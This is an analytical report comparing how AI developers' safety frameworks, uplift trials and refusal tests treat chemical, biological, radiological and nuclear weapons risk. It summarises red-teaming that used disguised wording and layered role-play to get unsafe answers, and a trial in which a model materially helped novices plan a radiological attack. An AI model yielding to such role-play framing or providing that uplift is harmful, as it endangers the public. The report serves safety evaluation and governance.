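| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: much of the relevant knowledge is secret | Less affected by secrecy, but a knowledge test says little about access to a source |
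| Severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes easily | Doubtful: probably only through economic damage |
| Net new | Not achievable by that actor, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 | Depends on the actor | Mostly fails: the technical barrier was already low |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt at once, or no feasible way to remedy it | Passes | Probably passes: disruption is immediate, though clean-up is possible |

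Nuclear risk is especially hard to measure, partly because of secrecy and partly because knowledge may not be the main obstacle to building a weapon. An evaluation has to track the potential for severe harm, and if the main obstacle is getting fissile material, even a test written by weapons designers with full access to secrets would do so poorly. Some evaluation is still possible, and OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to probe a version of its o1 model without safety training.

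The criteria of plausibility and novelty are also hard to meet together for nuclear weapons. A state could plausibly build a bomb with help from AI, but states have already built bombs without it, so the result would be new only if AI made the programme faster, cheaper or better hidden. A bomb built by a small group would be new, but it is much less plausible.

Radiological risk, by contrast, fits the criteria of severity and novelty poorly, because a dirty bomb is less destructive than a nuclear weapon and technically simpler to build. More testing in secure facilities might solve part of the nuclear problem, but it would not change either of these facts about dirty bombs.

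### The move to a research category

In the same 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities and put them together in a new group of research categories. These cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for them, and to publish summaries where feasible. Unlike the tracked categories, they have no capability thresholds. OpenAI said it would still train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and test those refusals.

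OpenAI gave several reasons in a note on the changes to its tracked categories. It wrote that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that making a working weapon takes considerable expertise and secret information. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

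These reasons support different conclusions. If physical barriers stop almost everyone, the risk from a chatbot is low and OpenAI can reasonably focus elsewhere. If the company cannot study the subject properly, it does not know how high the risk is, and the natural response is more testing with the government. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which suggests that the difficulty of measurement was a major factor. It is sensible to require mature evaluations before setting a threshold, but whether they exist is a poor guide to how dangerous a category is.

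Almost all of the reasoning also concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI called radiological risks "related but distinct" and said its nuclear work informed its work on them. It gave nuclear research priority because nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe. It did not explain separately why radiological capabilities failed the criteria. However, its definition of the research category does distinguish the two, since a model would qualify by enabling someone to create a radiological threat, or by enabling or significantly accelerating undetected progress towards a nuclear one. The nuclear part of this definition fits a state programme much better than OpenAI's 2023 thresholds did.

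OpenAI's decision to reduce CBRN to biology and chemistry attracted little attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported criticism of OpenAI's decisions to drop persuasion as a tracked risk and to allow for weaker safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model, but did not mention the nuclear change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objected strongly to several parts of the update but accepted this one, calling biological weapons "by far the biggest of the four threats". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another detailed critique, welcomed the research categories in general but did not comment on the reduction of CBRN.

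Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They praised OpenAI for justifying its decision to demote nuclear and radiological risks but wanted it to state which criteria each excluded risk failed. This is a fair request, and meeting it would have forced OpenAI to assess the two hazards separately. The practical effect of the demotion is less clear because, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), evaluations under the framework are requested but not strictly required, even for tracked risks.

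Regulation has since led OpenAI to restore a CBRN category with all four hazards in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold that a serious radiological attack might well reach. OpenAI nevertheless repeated its 2025 reasons almost word for word and said it was still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. The definitions of the framework's two higher risk tiers mention only biological and chemical threats.

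## What tests show about nuclear and radiological help from models

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into a research category in April 2025 partly because it found them hard to measure. Direct evidence on these two hazards is still scarce. Gupta and colleagues compared their study with ten earlier human-participant studies of CBRN uplift, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked on a mix of hazards, found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

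### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI had tested a model for both hazards shortly before it made the change, and it published the results in the o1 system card in December 2024. It used two sets of questions and a series of expert conversations. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other had harder questions about creating radiological and nuclear threats, which required expert or tacit knowledge.

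OpenAI's nine radiological and nuclear specialists talked freely with the version of o1 that had no safety training. They first took a short course on the risk scale in OpenAI's framework and a 20-question quiz, then used the scale to rate each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical.

The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. The specialists initially rated four conversations High, but OpenAI sent these to additional experts, and all four ended up as Low or Medium. Only conversations rated High or above got this second review, so the procedure could correct overestimates of the danger but not underestimates. The published scale also gave the specialists little guidance, because none of its examples involved a nuclear or radiological weapon.

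OpenAI concluded that the released version of o1 could not "meaningfully assist" anyone trying to develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. This was partly because it refused every prompt that the experts had linked to a Medium or High risk. OpenAI also said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category for US nuclear secrets, and so could not properly assess some steps in weapons development. It thought a full evaluation would need help from the US Department of Energy, both on weapons development and on securing nuclear and radiological material. The gap on security may matter more than the gap on weapon design, because the main obstacle for most attackers is getting the material.

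None of these tests compared people who had the model with people who did not. They measured o1's knowledge and its ability to explain, and newer models have long since surpassed o1.

### How Amazon and Nemesys Insights measured uplift

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison for all four hazards in a study published in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part after the researchers checked everyone's background. They chose people with a little relevant training because they thought people with none could not act on a model's advice, and experts could already plan an attack without it.

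Group A planned with a search engine and later revised its plans with the model, group B had only the search engine, and group C had the model from the start. The first day's session lasted six hours, and group A's revision session lasted four. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it by a false name. They held 6,829 conversations with it, or about 19 for each plan they wrote or revised with its help.

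Two kinds of expert scored the plans blind. Technical experts judged the science. Operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing, judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical steps without getting caught. Both also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. Each plan received four to six sets of scores, and an extra expert scored it when two others disagreed widely.

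Before calling any uplift "material", Gupta and colleagues required at least one score to rise in both of their comparisons, for writing plans and for revising them. Each rise had to pass two further tests:

- It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction that makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, for example, each one would have to meet a level of 0.25%.
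- It had to equal at least 10% of the scale. On an estimate of probability, that means ten percentage points, so a rise from 12% to 20% would not count even if chance could not explain it.

Under this rule, a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not count as providing material uplift. This strictness reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. Where the study found no material uplift, the model may still have helped, but too little to count or with only one of the two kinds of plan.

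### Results by hazard

The last two columns of the table give the experts' average estimates for plans that participants wrote or revised with the model. They show the technical or operational panel's average, whichever was lower. The thresholds in brackets come from records of past plots.

| Hazard | People in groups A, B and C | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
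|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%), for delivering material | Not assessed |

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and they exceeded all the other thresholds too. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the science, and the improvement was too small to count as material uplift. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In at least one domain, which Gupta and colleagues do not name, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other.

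In the column on expert-level instruction, the experts gave almost the same share of high ratings in the chemical and radiological domains, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Perhaps the chemical participants could find most of what they needed with a search engine, or perhaps they failed to make good use of the model's answers. Either way, a developer should not rely on the quality of a model's answers alone, because on that measure the two hazards would have seemed equally worrying.

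Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model had given any technical instructions, and found that it had for 96% to 97.8% of plans, depending on the hazard. They looked for a response that contained at least one instructional keyword, such as "steps", and one technical keyword, such as a unit of measurement. Almost any conversation about science would pass this check, so it did little to distinguish one hazard from another.

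### Checking the study's figures

The group sizes in the table add up to 531, but Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants and do not explain the difference. It is too small to affect the findings.

Gupta and colleagues list 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones, which makes 78, but their conclusion refers to 67. They counted 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts, and these were probably the same 11 people, which would bring the total to 67. Elsewhere, though, they write only that the two panels "largely coincided".

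A more important problem is that the rule for material uplift requires a gain both in writing plans and in revising them, but Gupta and colleagues mention significant gains only in writing plans when they describe the radiological results. They marked the hazard as meeting the rule, so some score presumably rose in both comparisons, but they do not discuss it. On average, the technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans revised with it. The operational experts gave averages of 21% for written plans and 28% for revised ones. These averages do not show whether the rule was met, because it depends on how much each score rose rather than its final value.

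The strength of the claim also varies. In the abstract, Gupta and colleagues report "confirmed material uplift" in the radiological domain. In a table comparing their study with others, they describe the overall result as below the threshold and the radiological result as "slightly above". The table's description seems safer to repeat.

The reliability thresholds need to be interpreted with particular care. Gupta and colleagues based them on how often known plots had succeeded. Of the 387 chemical plots in their database, 214 led to a release, which gave a threshold of 55%. Of the 42 radiological plots, three led to the use of radioactive material (not necessarily in a dirty bomb), for a threshold of 7%. No radiological plot had caused 100 casualties, so they set the threshold for mass casualties at 2%, based on a single case with 50 casualties.

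As a result, the radiological plans had a much lower threshold to pass. Their 23% chance of delivery would have failed the chemical threshold and narrowly failed the biological one, while the chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological threshold. Some of the difference between hazards in these columns therefore comes from the history of terrorism rather than the model. The reliability test also does not compare the plans with the control group's. Plans written with only a search engine might have exceeded the same thresholds, so passing the test is not evidence of uplift.

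### How much weight the radiological result can bear

The main finding does use a control group, and it is the best evidence so far that a model can help non-experts plan a radiological attack. It is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument that the main obstacle to a radiological weapon is getting the materials, not technical knowledge. If that were true, a model that supplies the knowledge should make little difference, yet this was the only hazard where the model clearly helped.

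One possible explanation is that beginners can make good use of advice on a fairly simple device but may still be unable to write a workable plan for a harder weapon, even after hours of help. If so, a model's advice improves written plans more when the technical barrier is low, but the difficulty of getting a dangerous source still limits how many people could carry them out.

The experts scored each step of the plans on the assumption that all the earlier steps had succeeded. This is a sensible way to compare steps, but it means that better advice on a late step could count as material uplift even if the attacker would never have obtained the source. The experts' estimates for whole plans reduce this problem somewhat because they took every step into account. Better advice on acquiring the source would be much more serious, so it matters a great deal which steps improved. Gupta and colleagues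 had evidently not settled this, since they made it a high priority to investigate "why and where" the model had helped.

All the scores are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. The technical experts gave the radiological plans an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon and a 21% chance of reaching the scenario's goal, which was to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation. These figures imply that roughly nine in ten successful deliveries would reach the goal. That rate looks high compared with the three known cases of use, none of which caused 100 casualties, but exposing people to dangerous radiation is easier than killing or badly injuring them. The estimates are therefore compatible with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's view that most dirty bombs would kill few people with radiation.

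The comparison probably made the model look more helpful than it would be in practice. The control group had a traditional search engine but no other AI model, and by 2026 a real attacker could easily have used one. The study measures what this model adds to a search engine, which may be much more than it adds to what rival models already offered. But participants had only hours to work, while an attacker might have months. More time could help someone overcome a model's mistakes, but it could also let someone without a model catch up.

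The design also has weaknesses. The radiological group that had the model from the start was the smallest in the study, with 35 people. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they say only that they tried to balance earlier experience with language models when assigning people to groups. Staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, but the experts may still have recognised a model's writing style. The rule for material uplift relied partly on group A's gains on the second day, some of which could reflect the extra day's work.

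### Different scenarios for different hazards

Comparisons between the four hazards are less reliable than comparisons within each one, because the participants had different backgrounds and faced different tasks.

| Hazard | Minimum training | Attacker in the scenario | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | Lone extremist | $7,500 | At least 100 casualties at a public event |
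| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology or a related life science | Lone extremist | $7,500 | At least 100 serious infections at a public event |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | Lone extremist | $7,500 | At least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation at a public event |
| Nuclear | None | Black-market smuggler | $75,000 | Acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and move it to another country |

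The radiological participants may have been unusually well prepared, since far fewer students take a course on radiation than one in chemistry or biology. People who had taken a radiation course may have known better what to ask, which could have increased the uplift. Their knowledge could also have improved the control group's plans and left the model less to add.

The nuclear scenario differed most from the others. Participants planned how to obtain fissile material, transport it and get it across a border, but they did not design, build or use a weapon. Gupta and colleagues set no minimum level of training because they thought that introductory nuclear physics courses teach little about weapon design and that no standard course covers smuggling.

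Testing smuggling plans was a reasonable choice for a study of non-experts, because a test of weapon design might have measured knowledge that a small group without fissile material could never use. But the finding of no material uplift applies only to planning to smuggle nuclear material. The study did not test whether the model could help with weapon design, enrichment or simulation, and by excluding experts it left out the state programmes that specialists expect to gain most from AI.

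The choice of experts fits the scenario less well. People could qualify as technical experts on the nuclear panel through decades of work at a reactor, which teaches them a lot about nuclear material but not necessarily how criminals move it. The operational experts' scores may therefore be more informative, and Gupta and colleagues consider operational uplift more important for nuclear smuggling.

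The two panels' average estimates of success were 8% and 14%. These estimates are hard to take literally as the odds that a smuggler with $75,000 would get enough material for a bomb. They are probably more useful for comparing plans than as forecasts.

The 17% threshold has a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues derived it from 23 known thefts or insider transfers of high-threat nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, and Gupta and colleagues treated the other four as possible successes. Such a record omits thefts that nobody noticed, and material that is still missing may never have reached a buyer.

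### Refusals and added ability

In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had uncovered and updated the system that screens conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests under the same framework, but they give no scores and do not say how many people took part.

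Safeguards like these usually work by making a model withhold information or by blocking its answers. If these did the same, the model may have kept the knowledge that helped participants the first time, and someone who bypassed the safeguards might still benefit from it. The follow-up result is good news about the product Amazon meant to release, but weaker evidence about what the model could do without its safeguards.

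Researchers can also test refusals without human participants. For *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues gave ten commercial models 200 dangerous requests, 50 for each hazard, and another 180 from an existing benchmark. They sent each request in plain wording, in disguised wording and inside layers of fictional role-play. Two raters classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

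On the 200 new requests, the median share of unsafe answers was 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% for role-play. Chemical requests drew the most unsafe answers, at 71.3%, followed by biological (65.7%), radiological (58.2%) and nuclear (55.1%). The share varied much more between models than between hazards. Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers 13% of the time overall, and Mistral Small 94%.

These are serious failures, but an unsafe answer does not necessarily help anyone. Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe even if the model repeated dangerous content from the request and added nothing of substance. Their classification also has no category for information that is dangerous in intent but wrong. Nobody in the study worked without a model, so the results could not show whether an unsafe answer offered more than a search engine would.

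How often a model refuses can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. A hypothetical model that knew nothing about radioactivity but answered every question would get the worst possible score on a refusal test, although its answers would be useless. An uplift study would find that this model didn't help people, and would find the same for an expert model that got a perfect refusal score by refusing every question. But the expert model could become dangerous as soon as someone found a way round its refusals.

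The two studies therefore rank the hazards differently. Radiological weapons ranked third for unsafe answers in Kumar and colleagues' study but were the only hazard with material uplift in Gupta and colleagues' study. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies measured different things and tested different models. Kumar and colleagues' title refers to "CBRN risk", but they measured how reliably models refuse, which is only one part of that risk. Their method is better suited to checking a safeguard after an uplift study has found a hazard worth guarding against.

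### What recent system cards cover

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain detailed tests for chemical and biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

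Biology also gets much more attention than chemistry. All the automated weapons tests concern biology, including a set of virology questions on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on experts' judgement. Two experts found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

No heading in the card's table of contents mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. The closest match is a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic gives "weapons development" as an example of such a field, so a state's nuclear programme might count. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below this threshold based on how much the model speeds up the company's own AI research and whether it could replace the researchers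 there. Those measures are a poor guide to how much it could help weapons designers.

Anthropic's summaries of later models also focus on chemical and biological weapons. These are the weapons covered in the risk summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, and in its page of model summaries (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku because it is not one of the most capable models. The next pair of models came out in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card by Mowshowitz (2026), discusses weapons under the heading "Biological Threats".

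Amazon's published testing was once just as narrow. Its framework covers all four hazards, but according to Gupta and colleagues, its 2025 study of the Nova Premier model consisted of three experts scoring responses to 120 biology prompts. The 2026 study was a large improvement and found material uplift in a domain the earlier one had not covered.

A developer may have run nuclear tests even if its system card has no nuclear section. The NNSA has helped Anthropic test Claude, for example, and secrecy may keep the results out of public documents. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out radiological weapons, since OpenAI and Amazon have published findings that cover them.

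## One threshold for four different hazards

A test result affects a model's release only when the developer compares it with a threshold. A single threshold for all four hazards has to describe dangerous help with a virus and with a nuclear bomb in the same terms. OpenAI wrote such a threshold in its first safety framework, in December 2023, and took most of the terms from biology.

### The four levels of OpenAI's 2023 framework

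OpenAI rated each model's CBRN risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. After adding safeguards, it would release a model only if the rating was Medium or lower, and keep developing one only if the rating was High or lower. The last column of the table shows wording that suits biology, and sometimes chemistry, better than radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Level | What the model could do | Wording that leans towards biology |
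|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | None |
| Medium | Help existing experts create a known CBRN threat, noticeably better than other resources could | "Plans for distribution", one of the examples of such help |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or help anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat | A biology course as the example of basic training; vaccines as the example of a defence |
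| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all create a known one, or carry out the whole production cycle without people | The comparison with a "CDC Class A biological agent"; the phrase "synthesis cycle" |

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reserves its top class for the agents that most threaten public health, such as smallpox and anthrax. OpenAI used the comparison to show how severe a new threat had to be, and described such agents as deadly and easy to transmit. An assessor can apply both criteria to a new virus, but ease of transmission doesn't apply to a bomb.

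The emphasis on new threats also comes from biology. OpenAI reasoned that defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or nonexistent against a new threat. Novelty is therefore a good warning sign for pathogens but a poor one for nuclear weapons, since a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city.

The rule about helping "anyone" create a known threat works badly for radiological and nuclear hazards. A dirty bomb is technically simple, so a model that clearly explained how to make one might count as Critical, the level at which OpenAI would stop development, even though most such devices would kill few people. No model could meet the rule for nuclear weapons, because models cannot supply plutonium.

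OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them, so reading them this literally may be unfair. But its next version supports the view that the scale had always been about biology. When OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in April 2025, it kept the comparison with a Class A agent. It also narrowed its rule on production without people, which had covered any CBRN threat, to a "biological threat". A model that could make a known chemical weapon entirely by itself would therefore not be Critical under that rule.

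### The current thresholds compared

Anthropic kept the four-part label for longer, and its thresholds still named all four hazards in May 2025. According to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026), it had added a second CBRN threshold that March, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. This threshold suited nuclear weapons better than any threshold about novices.

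Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the new version's weapons thresholds as chemical and biological. The weapons thresholds in the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are also chemical and biological. The policy could now cover nuclear and radiological weapons only under its broad threshold for automated research.

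Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still covers all four hazards together. So does Amazon's framework, which Gupta and colleagues quote.

| Threshold | Hazards | Who receives the help | What help counts | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biological, chemical | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | No separate figure; the whole framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
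| OpenAI, Critical | Biological and partly chemical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a new threat, or producing a biological one without people | Comparable to a new Class A agent |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Chemical, biological | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
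| Anthropic, new weapons | Chemical, biological | A well-resourced team | Replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, tracked level | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios, leading to a material risk of attack | "Significant but not severe" |
| Google, critical level | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios, compared with having no generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |
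| Amazon | All four | A "non-subject matter expert" | Interactive instruction and material uplift, enough to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | No figure in the quoted wording; its 2026 study used 100 casualties |

Microsoft and Meta also differed in this way. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covered all four hazards, and its test was whether a model gave significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon. Meta's framework of the same month covered only chemical and biological weapons.

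The choice of baseline may matter as much as the list of hazards. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. A new model that was no better than its rivals could therefore provide a lot of uplift by Google's measure and none by Meta's. Google can still consider rival models when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

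Anthropic's threshold for new weapons names chemical weapons but in effect covers almost only biological ones. Its benchmark is COVID-19, which killed millions of people, so a new chemical weapon would have to be vastly deadlier than any used so far to qualify. The wording also could not simply be extended to nuclear weapons, because Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing the weapons it covers, whereas the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is getting the material.

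Google's critical level refers to additional "expected harm", and this is the only wording in the table that could in principle put all four hazards on one scale. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do, so the harm a model adds is:

added expected harm = increase in probability × harm if the attack succeeds

Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a dirty bomb attack that would kill ten people. That adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 expected death. Suppose it also adds 0.005 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people. That adds 0.00005 × 100,000 = 5 expected deaths, so the nuclear uplift is the bigger problem even though it is a much smaller increase in probability.

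These numbers are invented. If the increase in the chance of a nuclear attack were ten times smaller, the dirty bomb would be the greater danger, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of ten. Google gives no figures for probability or harm, so outsiders cannot check how it would weigh one against the other.

Google's lower, tracked level may suit radiological weapons best, since an attack that contaminates a district and injures some people could well be significant without being severe. But Google promises a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only for models that reach the critical level.

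Vague wording is common. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and criticised words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that came without measurable conditions. A reader can guess what "severe" means for a single hazard, but when one threshold covers four, the word might refer to a contaminated street or a destroyed city.

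OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September.

### When biological tests decide for other hazards

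A developer can set one threshold for several hazards and judge whether a model has crossed it by testing for one of them. OpenAI does this for its biological and chemical category. It wrote in a footnote to its 2025 framework that biological threats were potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it would prioritize biological evaluations and use them "as indicators" for the whole category. It still promised safeguards against both.

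Greater severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not show that biological results can substitute for chemical ones. That depends on whether models improve in both areas together.

OpenAI applied the rule in 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High for the entire biological and chemical category, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice "create severe biological harm". OpenAI called this ability its "defined threshold" and left out chemical harm, although the threshold in its framework covers known biological or chemical threats.

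Anthropic relied on similar evidence for a threshold that named all four hazards. The uplift trial it used in 2025 to help decide on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 was mainly about biology, according to a comparison of studies by Gupta and colleagues. The trial had 8 to 10 people in each condition, and Anthropic combined it with red teaming by experts. People did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic applied its stronger protections only to Opus 4. This was a reasonable response to biological risk, but it gave the public little evidence about whether either model was safe with respect to chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

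Official guidance can have the same gap. Gupta and colleagues note that draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, covers all four hazards, but an appendix covers only chemical and biological ones.

Using biology as a substitute for the other hazards is safe if models always become dangerous in biology first. A developer would then add safeguards in time for every hazard, though perhaps earlier than necessary for some. But if a model became dangerous in another domain while its biological results still looked acceptable, the safeguards would come too late.

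The Amazon study found one such case, a model that gave material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological ones. This is only one model, and the result has the weaknesses described earlier, but one clear exception is enough to show that models do not always provide uplift for biological weapons first.

The evidence on OpenAI's narrower practice of using biology as a stand-in for chemistry is mixed. The Amazon study found no material uplift in either field, so a developer that tested only biology would have reached the right conclusion about chemistry on that measure. But experts rated a much larger share of the chemical plans than the biological ones as expert-level, and the model came closer to material uplift in chemistry. If models tend to advance faster in chemistry, developers that rely on biological tests will learn of the chemical risk late.

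### Three rules applied to the same results

A developer with one CBRN threshold and four sets of results needs a rule for combining them. Take the Amazon study's findings on material uplift, and write 1 where there was material uplift and 0 where there was none. In the order chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the results are (0, 0, 1, 0). Here are three possible rules:

- If any hazard is enough, the verdict is the largest of the four numbers, which is 1. The model has crossed the threshold.
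- If all the hazards must show uplift, the verdict is the smallest number, which is 0. The model has not crossed it.
- If biology stands for the rest, the verdict is the second number, which is also 0, whatever the others are.

This illustration does not describe any company's decision. The next table repeats the exercise with the share of plans that experts rated expert-level or better. The study's cut-off for this measure was 10%, and the 20% cut-off is invented for comparison.

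| Measure | Hazards that meet it | Any hazard is enough | All must meet it | Biology stands for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Radiological | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Expert-level ratings, 10% cut-off | All four | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Expert-level ratings, 20% cut-off | Chemical, radiological, nuclear | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The rules give different results only when the hazards behave differently. At the 10% cut-off, they give the same result. At 20%, biology falls just short of the cut-off at 19%, and a developer relying on biology would miss three hazards.

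If any one hazard is enough to cross the threshold, adding tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A developer can reduce this by making each test stricter, but will then miss some real effects.

Requiring a positive result for all four hazards is much worse. If a model gives dangerous help with every hazard and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all four tests detect it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More importantly, a model that could help a novice start a pandemic would pass if it couldn't help a nuclear smuggler. No developer is likely to adopt this rule deliberately, but averaging scores across the four hazards can have a similar effect, because three low scores pull down the average even when the fourth is high.

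Google's and Amazon's wording seems to mean that any one of the four hazards is enough to meet the threshold, since a weapon of any one type is "a CBRN weapon". Gupta and colleagues do not explain how to combine the hazards. Amazon did not need a combined verdict, because it responded to the radiological finding separately.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the text of their commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A joint threshold without a stated rule would fail this standard, because two honest assessors could accept every number in results like Amazon's and still disagree about whether the threshold had been breached.

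### The four-part label in law

OpenAI and Meta had narrowed their categories to biology and chemistry by April 2025. In the next eight months, three sets of rules adopted the four-part CBRN label.

In July the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. In September California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

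The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June used the same four words and set a minimum of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These rules specify which hazards a developer has to consider. They don't require one threshold for all four, so a company could use a separate threshold for each and still comply. They also don't specify how likely each hazard is or which deserves the most testing.

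OpenAI (2026) announced its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May and kept its older framework as the foundation. To comply with the law, the new document restores the CBRN label and defines the risk in nearly the same words as the EU code, including the reference to accidents. But the law changed little about OpenAI's underlying approach. OpenAI states in the document that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and gives priority to biological evaluations.

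This leaves a gap in the framework's three risk tiers. Tier 1 is for models that give minimal or minor help, or that lower barriers for experts, while tiers 2 and 3 are defined by biological and chemical threats. A model that gave novices a lot of help only with radiological weapons would be too dangerous for tier 1 but not meet the definition of tier 2 or 3.

Amazon's unreleased model might have been such a case. If more than 50 of the 100 people in the study's radiological scenario were seriously injured, the attack would exceed California's minimum. OpenAI's summary of that minimum includes more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, although OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm. The omission matters most for radiological weapons, which would probably injure or contaminate more people than they killed.

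Anthropic also separates legal compliance from its own policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the policy for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves California's numerical definition to other documents. This sensibly keeps the policy focused on the worst dangers, but readers have to check two documents to find out how the company treats dirty bombs.

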